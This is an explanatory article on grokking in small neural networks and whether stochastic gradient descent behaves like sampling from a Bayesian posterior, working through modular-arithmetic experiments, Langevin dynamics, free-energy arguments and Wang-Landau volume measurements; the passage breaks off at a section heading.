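# Grokking as evidence on whether neural network training samples from a Bayesian posterior

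## What is grokking, and what does it mean to say that training samples from a posterior?

Grokking is when a neural network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on unseen data only long after its training accuracy has reached 100%. Before then, it does little better than guessing on the unseen data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported and named the pattern in *Grokking* (2022).

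A neural network computes a function that depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Gradient descent trains the network by starting from random weights and changing them in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of the data instead of all of it. A network generalises when it also gives right answers on data it wasn't trained on.

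Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, so they can fit the same data in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of them useless on new data. Why training so often finds a useful one is a long-standing question in deep learning. One proposed answer compares training to drawing a network's weights at random many times and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. According to this proposal, the functions that appear most often among the kept draws generalise well, and gradient descent finds functions in roughly the same proportions. Training would then be an approximate form of Bayesian sampling. Grokking is a test case for this idea because a single network, trained on one data set, first learns a function that fits the training data but fails on new data, and only much later learns one that also generalises.

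### Modular addition

The standard example of grokking is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, called the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 97, the sum of 60 and 50 is 13, because 110 − 97 = 13. The addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Power and colleagues trained a network on a random fraction of the entries and used the rest to measure generalisation. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 60 is larger than 50 or that either is a number, so the task is like filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. The network was a small transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, with about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

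Their most extreme curves come from a related task, division modulo 97, with half of the table in the training set. Accuracy on the training half came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely changed until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Loss on this unseen half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. Early in such a run, the weights are a memorising solution, which fits the training data but fails elsewhere. By the end, they are a generalising solution. The delay is the number of steps between fitting the training data and generalising.

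Division and addition are closely related, because every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number. Multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 therefore amounts to adding exponents modulo 96, and dividing them amounts to subtracting exponents. For a network that receives its inputs as bare symbols, multiplication is then the same task as addition, and division the same task as subtraction, up to a renaming of the symbols.

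The length of the delay depends heavily on how much data the network has. On a task about composing permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table available, each 1% cut in the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, while the time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise almost together and there is almost no grokking. Weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes Power and colleagues tried. Adding noise to the training also helped. They left weight decay out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found the delay outside neural networks, in linear regression and Gaussian processes.

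Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a grokked network computes. Their network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs and generalised after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). It turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes a rotation. For each candidate answer c to a + b, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) at five frequencies w and adds the results. Each cosine is largest when c is correct, and the five reinforce one another only at the right answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The researchers tracked the five frequencies through training and found three phases. The network memorised the training pairs until about epoch 1,400. From then until about epoch 9,400,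 the circular algorithm developed while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. In the last phase, up to epoch 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers and the network began to answer unseen pairs correctly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives this account.

Nanda and colleagues also report that their networks never grokked modular arithmetic without regularisation such as weight decay, whereas the 2022 division run grokked without any. The set-ups differ in at least two ways that could matter. The 2022 run was allowed a million steps and used random batches, while the main 2023 run lasted 40,000 epochs and used the whole training set for every step.

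### From random weights to a posterior over functions

The Bayesian account concerns functions, and several settings of the weights can express the same one. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights and leaves every output as it was. In modular addition a function is a completely filled-in table, right or wrong. If p(θ) is the distribution from which a network's initial weights θ come, usually a bell curve around zero for each weight, then the probability that a random draw expresses the function f is

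P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where the bracket equals 1 if the weights θ express f and 0 otherwise. This is the function prior. It depends on the architecture and on p(θ), and no data enter into it.

The prior is very uneven. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew up to 10^10 random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The counts followed a law in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its frequency rank. By that law, the most common function accounts for about 1% of draws, and the probabilities span an estimated 39 orders of magnitude.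 Most of that range is extrapolated, because 10^10 draws can reveal only the most probable functions. The frequent functions were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could describe their outputs briefly.

Training data come in by elimination. Take the random draws and throw out every one that gets any training example wrong. The proportions among the survivors are the Bayesian posterior. For a function that fits the training set S,

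P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S, and for every other function the posterior is zero. Conditioning leaves the ratios among the surviving functions alone: if one came up a thousand times as often as another before the elimination, it still does afterwards.

When half of the modular addition table is hidden, about 4,700 entries are free, and 97^4,700 different tables agree with the training data, only one of which is correct. The posterior puts most of its weight on the correct table only if that table's prior probability exceeds that of all the others combined. The volume hypothesis is that solutions that generalise fill most of the available space, and researchers have tested it directly.

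P_SGD(f|S) is the corresponding quantity for real training. It is the fraction of training runs on S, each starting from fresh random weights, that end at the function f. The Bayesian sampling hypothesis is the claim that P_SGD(f|S) is close to P_B(f|S). Valle Pérez and colleagues had needed a similar claim for their mathematical bounds on generalisation, and informally assumed that SGD samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly.

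Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, set out to measure both sides. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset. They stopped each run at the first epoch with no training errors. To make functions countable, they identified each one by its answers on 100 test images, which allows 2^100 (about 10^30) possibilities. They repeated the training a million times and counted how often each function appeared.

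Nobody can estimate the posterior by drawing random networks and discarding those that misclassify the training images, because random weights would practically never classify 10,000 images correctly. The researchers instead used the fact that, as the layers of a random network grow infinitely wide, its outputs come to follow a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that can be conditioned on data with exact formulas. They drew another million functions from that conditioned distribution. This works directly for squared-error loss, but cross-entropy, the more usual loss in classification, required a further approximation.

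The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. For the functions that came up often, P_SGD and P_B typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function that fits the training set has a posterior probability of about 10^−30. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability on both sides, and they were the same functions. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian sample. Correlations of a similar kind, some of them looser, appeared for

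- convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images;
- a recurrent network (an LSTM) on film reviews;
- a fully connected network on measurements of the ionosphere;
- Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta, four variants of SGD.

This is strong evidence about the most probable functions. A million runs are too few to detect a function with a probability far below one in a million, so the comparison does not test most of the thirty orders of magnitude, and Mingard and colleagues offer only a conjecture about functions with high error. A tenfold discrepancy is also small only on a logarithmic scale, since it can determine which of two functions a single run is likely to return.

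They concede that there are differences, which they call second-order. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the learning rate lowered it to 2.14%. P_B doesn't depend on batch size or learning rate, so it can't account for these changes. The four variants of SGD also fell into two groups with noticeably different distributions.

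The gap was larger when the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The Bayesian sample then had an average error of 5.8%, against 13.4% for the trained networks. Functions that both methods found held 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the probability from training, so about three quarters of the training runs ended at functions that the Bayesian sample had missed. Mingard and colleagues favour an explanation that fits this result. They picture each function as a basin in the space of weights, where P_B measures the size of the basin and P_SGD measures the size of the area from which training flows into it. When basins differ in size by many orders of magnitude, the two measures should be correlated. Noisy labels make the posterior much flatter, so other influences on training can have a visible effect. If this explanation is right, we should expect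 training to agree with the posterior only where the posterior is strongly biased. The image experiments cannot establish whether it is strongly biased for half of a modular addition table.

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) show in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* that in the infinite-width limit, the internal features of a two-layer network stay as they were in the prior, whatever the data. The circles that Nanda and colleagues found are features that a finite-width network learned during training. A Gaussian process estimate of P_B, which relies on the infinite-width limit, could therefore be accurate for digits but misleading for modular arithmetic. Later work returned to small discrete problems. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) combined a prior over Boolean functions with an approximate likelihood and accurately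 predicted the distribution they measured for networks trained with SGD.

### Langevin dynamics, temperature and weight decay

The experiments on images show a correlation without a mechanism. A mechanism does exist for one idealised kind of training, Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step:

change in w = −η ∇C(w) + √(2Tη) ξ.

Here w stands for the weights, C the quantity that training lowers, η the learning rate, and ξ fresh random numbers from a standard normal distribution. T sets the strength of the noise and is called the temperature, after the corresponding quantity in physics.

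To find where such a process spends its time, imagine a great many copies of the network training at once, and let p(w) be their density at the point w. The gradient carries copies downhill, which gives a flow of −p∇C. The noise carries copies from crowded places to empty ones, which gives a flow of −T∇p. The density stops changing once the two flows cancel everywhere:

p∇C + T∇p = 0, so ∇(ln p) = −∇C/T, and therefore p(w) ∝ exp(−C(w)/T).

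In this state, called equilibrium, low values of C are more probable than high ones, increasingly so as the temperature falls.

Weight decay enters through C. Suppose that training lowers the loss L plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which is what plain weight decay does. The equilibrium then splits into two factors:

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T) × exp(−λ‖w‖²/2T).

The second factor is a bell curve centered at zero with variance T/λ for each weight. It acts as a prior, making small weights more probable than large ones before any data arrive. The first factor acts as the likelihood. If L is the cross-entropy summed over the training set, then exp(−L) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct training labels. At T = 1, the product of the two factors is exactly the posterior of Bayes' theorem, as Smith and Le (2017) explain in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization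 and Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

This posterior is related to P_B(f|S) but can differ from it. P_B assigns zero probability to any function that makes a training error, whereas the Langevin posterior penalises errors by degree. P_B's prior also comes from the distribution of initial weights, while weight decay and temperature determine the Langevin prior, and the initial weights no longer matter once training reaches equilibrium. Without weight decay, there may be no equilibrium. Once a typical network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the cross-entropy towards zero, so exp(−L/T) does not decay at large weights and cannot be normalised.

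Sampling from a posterior also differs from finding its highest point. If a model has 10,000 weights, each with a standard normal prior, and there is no data, the most probable setting has every weight at zero. But a random draw almost always lies at a distance of about √10,000 = 100 from that point, because there is far more volume at that distance than near zero. Gradient descent with weight decay and no noise moves towards a peak, while Langevin dynamics returns typical draws. Smith and Le argue that this difference can favour generalisation, because a posterior sample lands in a basin with probability proportional to the basin's total mass. They say this helps explain why one sample often has a lower test error than the lowest point of C.

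*Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) showed that SGD converges to true posterior samples if one adds the right amount of noise and gradually shrinks the step size. Plain SGD gets its noise only from the random choice of batches. Smith and Le calculate the strength of that noise as roughly ηN/B, where η is the learning rate, N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. If the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point in parameter space, SGD would be Langevin dynamics with a temperature proportional to this number, but in real networks the noise varies with both. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows how to tune SGD with a constant learning rate so that its long-run distribution matches a posterior as closely as possible, though the match is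 still approximate.

The teaching notes *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* compare the points SGD visits with the posterior in two small models. The first is a normal distribution with two unknown parameters and 200 data points. With the right learning rate, the SGD points lay close to the exact posterior, but this is an easy case because the loss curves by similar amounts in both directions. The second is a mixture of two normal distributions, which is more like a neural network and in which many parameter settings describe the same distribution. For the mixture, the SGD points differed from the posterior in position and shape even at the matching temperature.

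Neither of the two grokking experiments fits the Langevin recipe. Power and colleagues' division run had no weight decay, so it lacked the Gaussian prior that weight decay supplies. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay but computed each gradient from the whole training set, which removes the batch noise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats such full-batch training as the zero-temperature limit, where the equilibrium distribution shrinks to the lowest points of C.

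### Free energy

To compare a memorising solution with a generalising one, it helps to treat each as a region of weight space and ask how much of the posterior it holds. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its posterior mass before normalisation. If the loss is roughly constant at L across a region, and the region takes up a share V of the prior, its mass is V exp(−L/T), and so

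F = L/T − ln V.

A region can have a low free energy because it fits the data well or because it takes up a large share of the prior. As an invented example, suppose that networks in two regions all classify every training example correctly. Those in the memorising region are very confident and have a total loss of 2, but the region takes up only e^−30 of the prior. Those in the generalising region are less confident and have a total loss of 5, but the region takes up e^−20. The prior stays fixed as the temperature changes.

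| Region | Total loss L | −ln V | F at T = 1 | F at T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 2 | 30 | 32 | 40 |
| Generalising | 5 | 20 | 25 | 45 |

At T = 1 the generalising region's free energy is lower by 7, so it holds e^7, or about 1,100, times as much of the posterior as the memorising region, although it fits slightly worse. At T = 0.2 differences in loss count five times as much, and the memorising region holds e^5, or about 150, times as much as the generalising one. The two regions hold equal shares at T = 0.3.

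For a region shaped like a simple bowl, Smith and Le give an approximation at T = 1:

F ≈ C(w₀) + ½ Σ ln(λᵢ/λ),

where w₀ is the bottom of the bowl, λ is the strength of the weight decay and each λᵢ is the curvature in one direction. A direction in which the bowl curves 100 times as strongly as the penalty alone adds ½ ln 100, or about 2.3. Narrow bowls therefore pay for every direction in which the weights need fine tuning. The formula fails where the loss is flat in some directions, as it commonly is in neural networks, and the local learning coefficient, a measure of how quickly the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance on the loss tightens, then takes the place of the curvatures.

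Free energies determine how much probability each region has at equilibrium, but not how long a network takes to reach equilibrium. In the example at T = 1, a network that starts in the memorising region will in the long run spend about 1,100 times as long in the other region. How long it takes to cross for the first time depends on what lies between the two regions, which the table doesn't include. Mingard and colleagues caution that the assumptions behind such physics arguments may hold only on prohibitively long time-scales. They suspect that a theory of which functions training reaches first would suit their experiments better, because they stopped each run as soon as the network made no errors on the training data.

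## Does the long memorising phase contradict the sampling hypothesis?

A reader of a weekly AI safety digest objected to the Bayesian sampling hypothesis soon after the first results on grokking. The digest had summarised an early version of Power and colleagues' paper in August 2021, in an issue also released as audio by the Alignment Newsletter Podcast (*Alignment Newsletter #159*, 2021). The reader took the hypothesis to mean that SGD is a fast approximation of rejection sampling, which draws random weights until some fit the training data. If the circuit that generalises (the part of the network that does the computation) is simpler than the circuit that memorises, rejection sampling should find it first, yet networks memorise first. If it isn't simpler, a sampler might find it at some point but should soon go back to memorising, yet grokked networks keep generalising.

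The same reader suggested a way to reconcile the long memorising phase with the sampling hypothesis. In small networks, SGD may move around a lot, and more starting points may lead to complicated memorising circuits than to simple generalising ones. A random jump would eventually take the network to the simpler circuit, where it would stay.

Another participant replied that people were taking the comparison with random sampling too seriously. Mingard and colleagues claim only a first-order match, on a logarithmic scale. Such a match explains why the language model GPT-3 answers the question "How many bonks are in a quoit?" in English words instead of random characters. Second-order differences could determine whether it invents a number or calls the question nonsense. The participant also called grokking a special case, in which roughly one answer generalises well and has a far higher prior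 than anything else, so results on handwritten digits may not apply to it.

### What a rejection sampler would do

Rejection sampling draws each network independently, so it doesn't move from one solution to another like the sampler in the dilemma. It accepts a network only if it fits the data. If generalising solutions make up a share g of the posterior, each accepted network generalises with probability g, whether it is the first or the thousandth. With g = 0.9, one accepted network in ten memorises on average. The first accepted network is already an exact sample from the posterior, so there is no memorising phase followed by a generalising one.

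The claim that a sampler should find the simpler circuit first is therefore correct if "simpler" means that generalising solutions together hold most of the posterior. In that case g is close to 1, and a rejection sampler almost always returns a network that generalises as soon as it fits. The claim that the sampler would then leave the generalising circuit requires a different procedure, such as Langevin dynamics, in which the next position depends on the present one. Such a sampler can spend a long time in one region before it first reaches another, so the order in which it reaches them doesn't show how much of the posterior each holds.

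The word "simpler" is also ambiguous, because it can describe one function or a whole class of functions. A particular wrong addition table can be far less probable than the right one even when the wrong tables are far more probable in total. In the digit experiments, there are 2^100 ways to label 100 test images. More than half of these labellings contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10^25 contains three or fewer. The posterior can favour accurate functions only if it gives each of them, on average, enough extra probability to make up for how few they are. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the posterior does this on the digit task.

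### How strongly must the prior favour addition?

575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* reports a run in which a network trained on addition modulo 113, using 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, but accuracy on the other 8,939 pairs then stayed near chance for thousands of epochs.

Each unseen pair has 113 possible answers, and log₂ 113 is about 6.82, so the number of tables that agree with the training data is

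113^8,939 = 2^(8,939 × 6.82) ≈ 2^61,000.

Only one of these tables is addition. To outweigh all the others combined, its prior probability must be about 2^61,000 times that of the average rival, a difference of 61,000 bits. The corresponding figure for the digits is 100 bits. Counting near misses as successes hardly changes the 61,000-bit figure, because only about 2^1,300 of the tables are right on at least 99% of the unseen pairs.

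That is less hopeless than it looks, because the average rival is itself extremely improbable. One can instead ask how rare addition could be among random networks and still come out ahead. Suppose that memorising networks are at chance on every pair outside their training set. Adding one more pair to the training set then eliminates 112 out of every 113 of them, and it eliminates none of the networks that compute addition. After 3,830 pairs, the memorising networks that survive make up about

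113^−3,830 ≈ 2^−26,000

of all random draws. On this assumption, addition holds most of the posterior if more than one random network in 2^26,000 computes it. Each further training pair lowers that bar by 6.8 bits, and a further 1% of the table lowers it by about 870.

A total of 26,000 bits spread over the roughly 400,000 weights of Power and colleagues' transformer is 0.065 bits per weight, enough to exclude about 4% of each weight's prior range. An algorithm that needs a few weights set precisely and leaves the rest free could take fewer bits than this to specify, but one that restricts most of the weights even mildly would take more. Counting functions doesn't show which case applies, so the measured volumes of the two kinds of solution matter.

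The count bears on the reply that grokking is a special case. If addition's prior is high enough to dominate the posterior, modular addition is a case of very strong bias, where Mingard and colleagues expect training and the posterior to agree best. A rejection sampler would return addition nearly every time, whereas gradient descent, stopped when it first fits the data, returns a wrong table. If that is only a second-order difference, the first-order claim has little content. If the wrong tables dominate instead, the posterior predicts the early memorising solution, and the later move to addition needs explaining. The reply is right that agreement on digits doesn't establish agreement here. But setting grokking tasks aside as exceptions narrows the hypothesis and requires a way to identify the exceptions in advance.

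### Three versions of the hypothesis

P_SGD(f|S) depends on when training stops, but P_B(f|S) does not. The hypothesis that they are close can therefore mean several things, and grokking bears on each differently.

The strictest version of the hypothesis is that a network is a posterior sample at every possible stopping point after it fits its training data. The proportion of runs that generalise would then have to equal g at all of those points. In a task where networks reliably grok, this proportion is near zero just after they fit the data and near one at the end of training. The training set is the same throughout, so g is a single number and can match at most one of these proportions. Grokking therefore refutes this version whatever the value of g, and nobody needs to measure a prior to show it.

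Mingard and colleagues make a weaker claim, because they define P_SGD at the first epoch with no training errors. They also trained some networks with Adagrad until 64 epochs had passed with no training errors, and found much the same correlation with the posterior, so the stopping point made little difference on digits. It matters much more in modular addition. Stopping 575-lab's network 64 epochs after it passed 99% training accuracy would have meant stopping at epoch 200, thousands of epochs before the memorising phase ended.

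Someone who wants to keep the demanding version could let the posterior change during training, by comparing the network at each moment with random weights whose loss is equally low. P_B does not distinguish between a network that gives each correct answer a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99.9%, but gradient descent keeps lowering the loss after the last training error has gone. Generalising solutions might be a small share of the weights with moderately low loss and a large share of those with very low loss. A sampler would then produce a rising proportion of generalising runs as the loss fell. This differs from the hypothesis that Mingard and colleagues tested, but it is reasonable, and it predicts that the balance of volume should shift towards generalising solutions at about the loss where networks start to generalise.

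A weaker version of the sampling hypothesis applies only to the end of very long training. The theory of Langevin dynamics supports this version, which holds only approximately for SGD because batch noise is uneven. Under this version, the proportion of runs that generalise should eventually settle at a value that doesn't depend on where the runs started, but a memorising phase of any length can come first. Statisticians expect a similar early phase in their own sampling methods and routinely discard it.

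Long-run theories of SGD can describe behavior around a single optimum. Mandt and colleagues describe SGD with a constant learning rate as moving towards an optimum and then bouncing around near it, and they derive a stationary distribution centered on that optimum. A network could settle into such a distribution around a memorising solution while remaining far from equilibrium between memorising and generalising. A flat training curve is therefore poor evidence that sampling has finished. The long-run version of the sampling hypothesis is also hard to refute unless someone specifies how long training must run, and it doesn't apply to networks whose training stops earlier.

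The weakest version of the hypothesis uses the posterior only to rank solutions. If generalising solutions have more posterior mass than memorising ones, training tends to favour them, but this version doesn't specify how soon training reaches them or by what route, so no delay could contradict it. It also doesn't require noise, so it could apply to networks trained without any, like those of Nanda and colleagues. Networks that reliably left a solution with more posterior mass for one with less would be evidence against it. However, it can't predict what a network will compute after a given amount of training, and that ability was much of the original appeal of comparing SGD to a sampler.

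### A two-state model of the delay

A small model shows how a process can sample correctly in the long run and still memorise for a long time. Suppose a network is always in one of two states, memorising or generalising. At each step, a memorising network switches with probability a = 0.0001. Suppose also that the generalising state has the lower free energy, by 5. At equilibrium it is then e^5, or about 148, times as probable as the memorising state. The flows in the two directions must balance at equilibrium, so the probability of switching back is

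b = a / e^5 ≈ 0.00000067 per step.

If g(t) is the chance that the network is generalising after t steps, then g changes at the rate a(1 − g) − bg. For a network that starts out memorising, the solution is

g(t) = a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t)).

The table gives this chance for the values above and for three variations.

| Switching rate a | Free-energy gap in favour of generalising | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
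|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.00001 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | −5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Doubling the free-energy gap makes no visible difference, because the network was already almost certain to end up in the generalising state. Cutting the switching rate to a tenth makes the transition take ten times as long. So we can infer something about the switching rate from the length of a delay, but almost nothing about the size of the gap.

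In the last row, the generalising solution is not favoured. The network occasionally finds it but leaves after 67 steps on average, much as supposed in the reader's dilemma. With a gap of 5 in favour of generalising, the average stay is about 1.5 million steps, and the chance of falling back within 40,000 steps is under 3%. If a grokked network keeps generalising, that is therefore some evidence about the gap, but only if the network is still moving between solutions as a sampler would, because a network that had stopped moving would also keep generalising.

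In this model, switching is equally likely at every step, so different runs should generalise at widely scattered times, which experiments can check. In the first row, one run in ten generalises within about 1,050 steps, and one in ten is still memorising after 23,000. The model also treats generalisation as a single sudden jump, which poorly describes Nanda and colleagues' main run, where the circular algorithm developed gradually. A long series of small moves would fit that run better and would give less scattered times.

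### Diffusion across the weights that fit

The two-state model assumes a switching rate without explaining it. One explanation, in circulation since January 2022, is that SGD has to diffuse across the set of weights with zero training loss. In a network with few spare weights, the settings that fit the data form separate regions, and training gets stuck in the first one it reaches. With many more weights than training examples, these regions merge into one connected region. Training first reaches the nearest part of it, which probably belongs to a memorising solution. The loss no longer gives training a direction there, so noise moves the weights at random until they reach a part that generalises. In sampling terms, the memorising phase is the time the sampler takes to spread out over the posterior.

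*How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) gives a mathematical version by modelling training as Langevin dynamics. In this model, the zero-loss region has narrow ravines and wide valleys, and the generalising solution most likely lies in a wide valley. The network covers a distance proportional to the number of steps as it descends to the region. It then moves through the region by random walk, so the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If the two distances are similar, the number of steps needed to generalise should be about the square of the number needed to memorise. This roughly fits Power and colleagues' division run, which took about a thousand steps to memorise and a million to generalise.

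The square rule fits other runs poorly. It assumes that a random step is about as long as a downhill one, and there is no general reason to expect that. In a smaller run that 575-lab recorded, with modulus 53 and half of the table in the training set, the network passed 99% training accuracy at epoch 93 and 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at epoch 1,637. The rule predicts that it would generalise at about epoch 8,600, the square of 93. Cutting the training data also delays generalising far more than memorising, so the time to generalise can't be a fixed function of the time to memorise.

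For the effect of data, Kozyrev turns to Eyring's formula, which chemists use to calculate the rates of reactions. In the units of free energy used here, the rate of crossing from one region to another is

rate ∝ exp(−(F_top − F_start)),

where F_start is the free energy of the region where the network begins and F_top that of the passage it has to go through. The free energy of the destination doesn't appear. Kozyrev then assumes that every training example removes the same fraction of the starting region's volume and leaves the passage almost unchanged. F_start then rises steadily as the data grow, the barrier falls by the same amount, and the time to generalise shrinks exponentially. This is the kind of dependence that Power and colleagues observed.

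Their figures also allow a check on the size of the effect. In their permutation task, 1% of the table is 144 of the 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Removing 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, so by Kozyrev's formula each example removes about a quarter of 1% of the starting volume. But if memorising networks perform at chance on unseen entries, each new example should eliminate 119 out of every 120 of them, or more than 99% of the volume. These figures are compatible if the passage shrinks almost as fast as the starting region, or if the network searches only a small and unusual part of the region. In either case, the argument correctly predicts the exponential shape but doesn't explain the rate.

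The source of the noise is a more basic difficulty. At exactly zero loss, every training example is fitted as well as possible and contributes no gradient, so the batch noise disappears. Kozyrev's model avoids this by adding independent Gaussian noise at every step, and Kozyrev merely expects ordinary SGD to behave the same way. With cross-entropy, the loss never quite reaches zero, so some batch noise remains, but it weakens as the fit improves. Nanda and colleagues' main run grokked with no batch noise at any stage, so a random walk driven by batch noise can't have carried that network to the generalising solution. The run did use weight decay, which keeps moving the weights even where the training loss is flat.

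## Do generalising solutions fill more of parameter space than memorising ones?

Counting tables can't show whether addition holds more of the posterior than all the wrong tables combined, because that depends on how many weight settings express each. Addition modulo 67 has 4,489 pairs. If half of them are in the training set and memorising networks are at chance on the rest, addition holds most of the posterior as long as more than one random network in about 2^13,600 computes it. Nobody could draw that many networks, but physicists have sampling methods for comparing volumes that differ by such factors.

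*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods, Wang-Landau sampling, to a small network that classified points on a spiral, and found that solutions that generalised better filled more of parameter space. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, then applied a version of Wang-Landau sampling to networks that grok.

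### How Wang-Landau sampling measures volume

Their network is a one-layer transformer of the kind Nanda and colleagues studied, with about 215,000 weights. It learned three tasks modulo 67, each from half of the possible (x, y) pairs: x + y, x² + y, and x³ + xy² + y. The researchers sorted weight settings by their accuracy on unseen pairs and the logarithm of their training loss. They divided the plane formed by these two quantities into bins to estimate each bin's entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight space that falls in it.

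An ordinary random walk through the weights would spend nearly all its time in the largest bins, which contain networks that fit nothing. Wang-Landau sampling corrects for this with a penalty S that it builds up as it goes:

1. Set the penalty to zero in every bin.
2. Move the weights a little, using random noise and a force that pushes them away from bins with a high penalty.
3. Raise the penalty of the bin where the weights now are.
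4. Repeat many millions of times, eventually making the increases smaller and smaller.

Suppose one bin has 1,000 times the volume of its neighbour. The walk at first spends about 1,000 times as long in the larger bin, so the penalty there rises faster. Once it exceeds the neighbour's penalty by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, it cancels the difference in volume and the walk visits both bins equally often. The final difference in penalty is therefore the logarithm of the volume ratio. The penalties give only relative volumes, but these are enough to compare memorising and generalising solutions.

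If L is the training loss and A the accuracy on unseen pairs, the force on each weight c is

d²c/dt² = −(∂S/∂ln L)(∂ln L/∂c) − (∂S/∂A)(∂A/∂c).

The second term uses the answers to the unseen pairs, which is acceptable here because the aim is not to learn addition. It lets the walk visit both memorising and generalising weights. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a smooth score that depends on how far the output for the right answer exceeds the highest output for a wrong one. They also confined each layer's weights to a fixed range, because the volumes could otherwise be infinite.

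The map for addition took 60 million steps, and each million took roughly 100 hours of GPU time. The researchers stopped when the map no longer changed substantially, which is a sensible criterion, but the walk may still have missed important regions.

### What the maps contain

At each level of training loss, one level of accuracy takes up the most volume in parameter space. Zhang and colleagues call networks at this accuracy equilibrium states, because a random draw from all weights with that loss would probably have this accuracy. For x + y and x² + y, the equilibrium states at low loss generalise. Weights that give the correct table therefore fill more of the low-loss volume than weights that give wrong ones, at least within the chosen ranges.

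Neither the equilibrium states nor trained networks generalise on x³ + xy² + y. Some weight settings reached about 20% accuracy, well above the 1.5% expected from guessing, but they were not typical. Volume thus correctly distinguishes the two tasks that networks eventually learn from the one they don't, although three tasks are a small sample.

Volume is much worse at predicting what a network computes during training. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with AdamW, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes and includes weight decay. On the map, a training run traces an L, because the loss falls while accuracy on unseen pairs stays low, and accuracy then climbs at low loss. Equilibrium states with the same loss already generalise while the trained network is still memorising. They call this gap in accuracy the high-entropy advantage and describe it as huge. The gap was larger for x²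 + y than for addition, and the delay before generalisation is also longer for x² + y.

These networks memorised at losses where generalising solutions had more volume than memorising ones. This is evidence against the version of the sampling hypothesis in which the posterior changes as the loss falls, because under that version a network memorises only at losses where memorising solutions have more volume.

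When the researchers rescaled the weights after every step to keep their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) at 30, the delay largely disappeared. AdamW's path was then only slightly below the equilibrium curve in networks of three widths. Under this constraint, the sampler found no severely memorising states.

A trained network can match a typical draw in accuracy and still differ from it in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares an AdamW network with an equilibrium network, both with norm 30 and perfect accuracy on unseen sums. When each was trained to memorise 500 random examples written in new symbols, while still training on the original sums, accuracy on unseen sums fell to about 75% in the AdamW network and about 95% in the equilibrium network. One of the AdamW network's attention matrices effectively used about 2 of its 128 possible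 directions, compared with about 97 in the equilibrium network. The second stage of training was repeated ten times, but from a single network of each kind, and the AdamW network began with a somewhat lower loss. The Bayesian sampling hypothesis concerns functions, so two networks that give the same answer to every sum can satisfy it while having very different weights. But this definition of a function leaves out how a network responds to further training, which matters in practice.

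### Is there a barrier between the two solutions?

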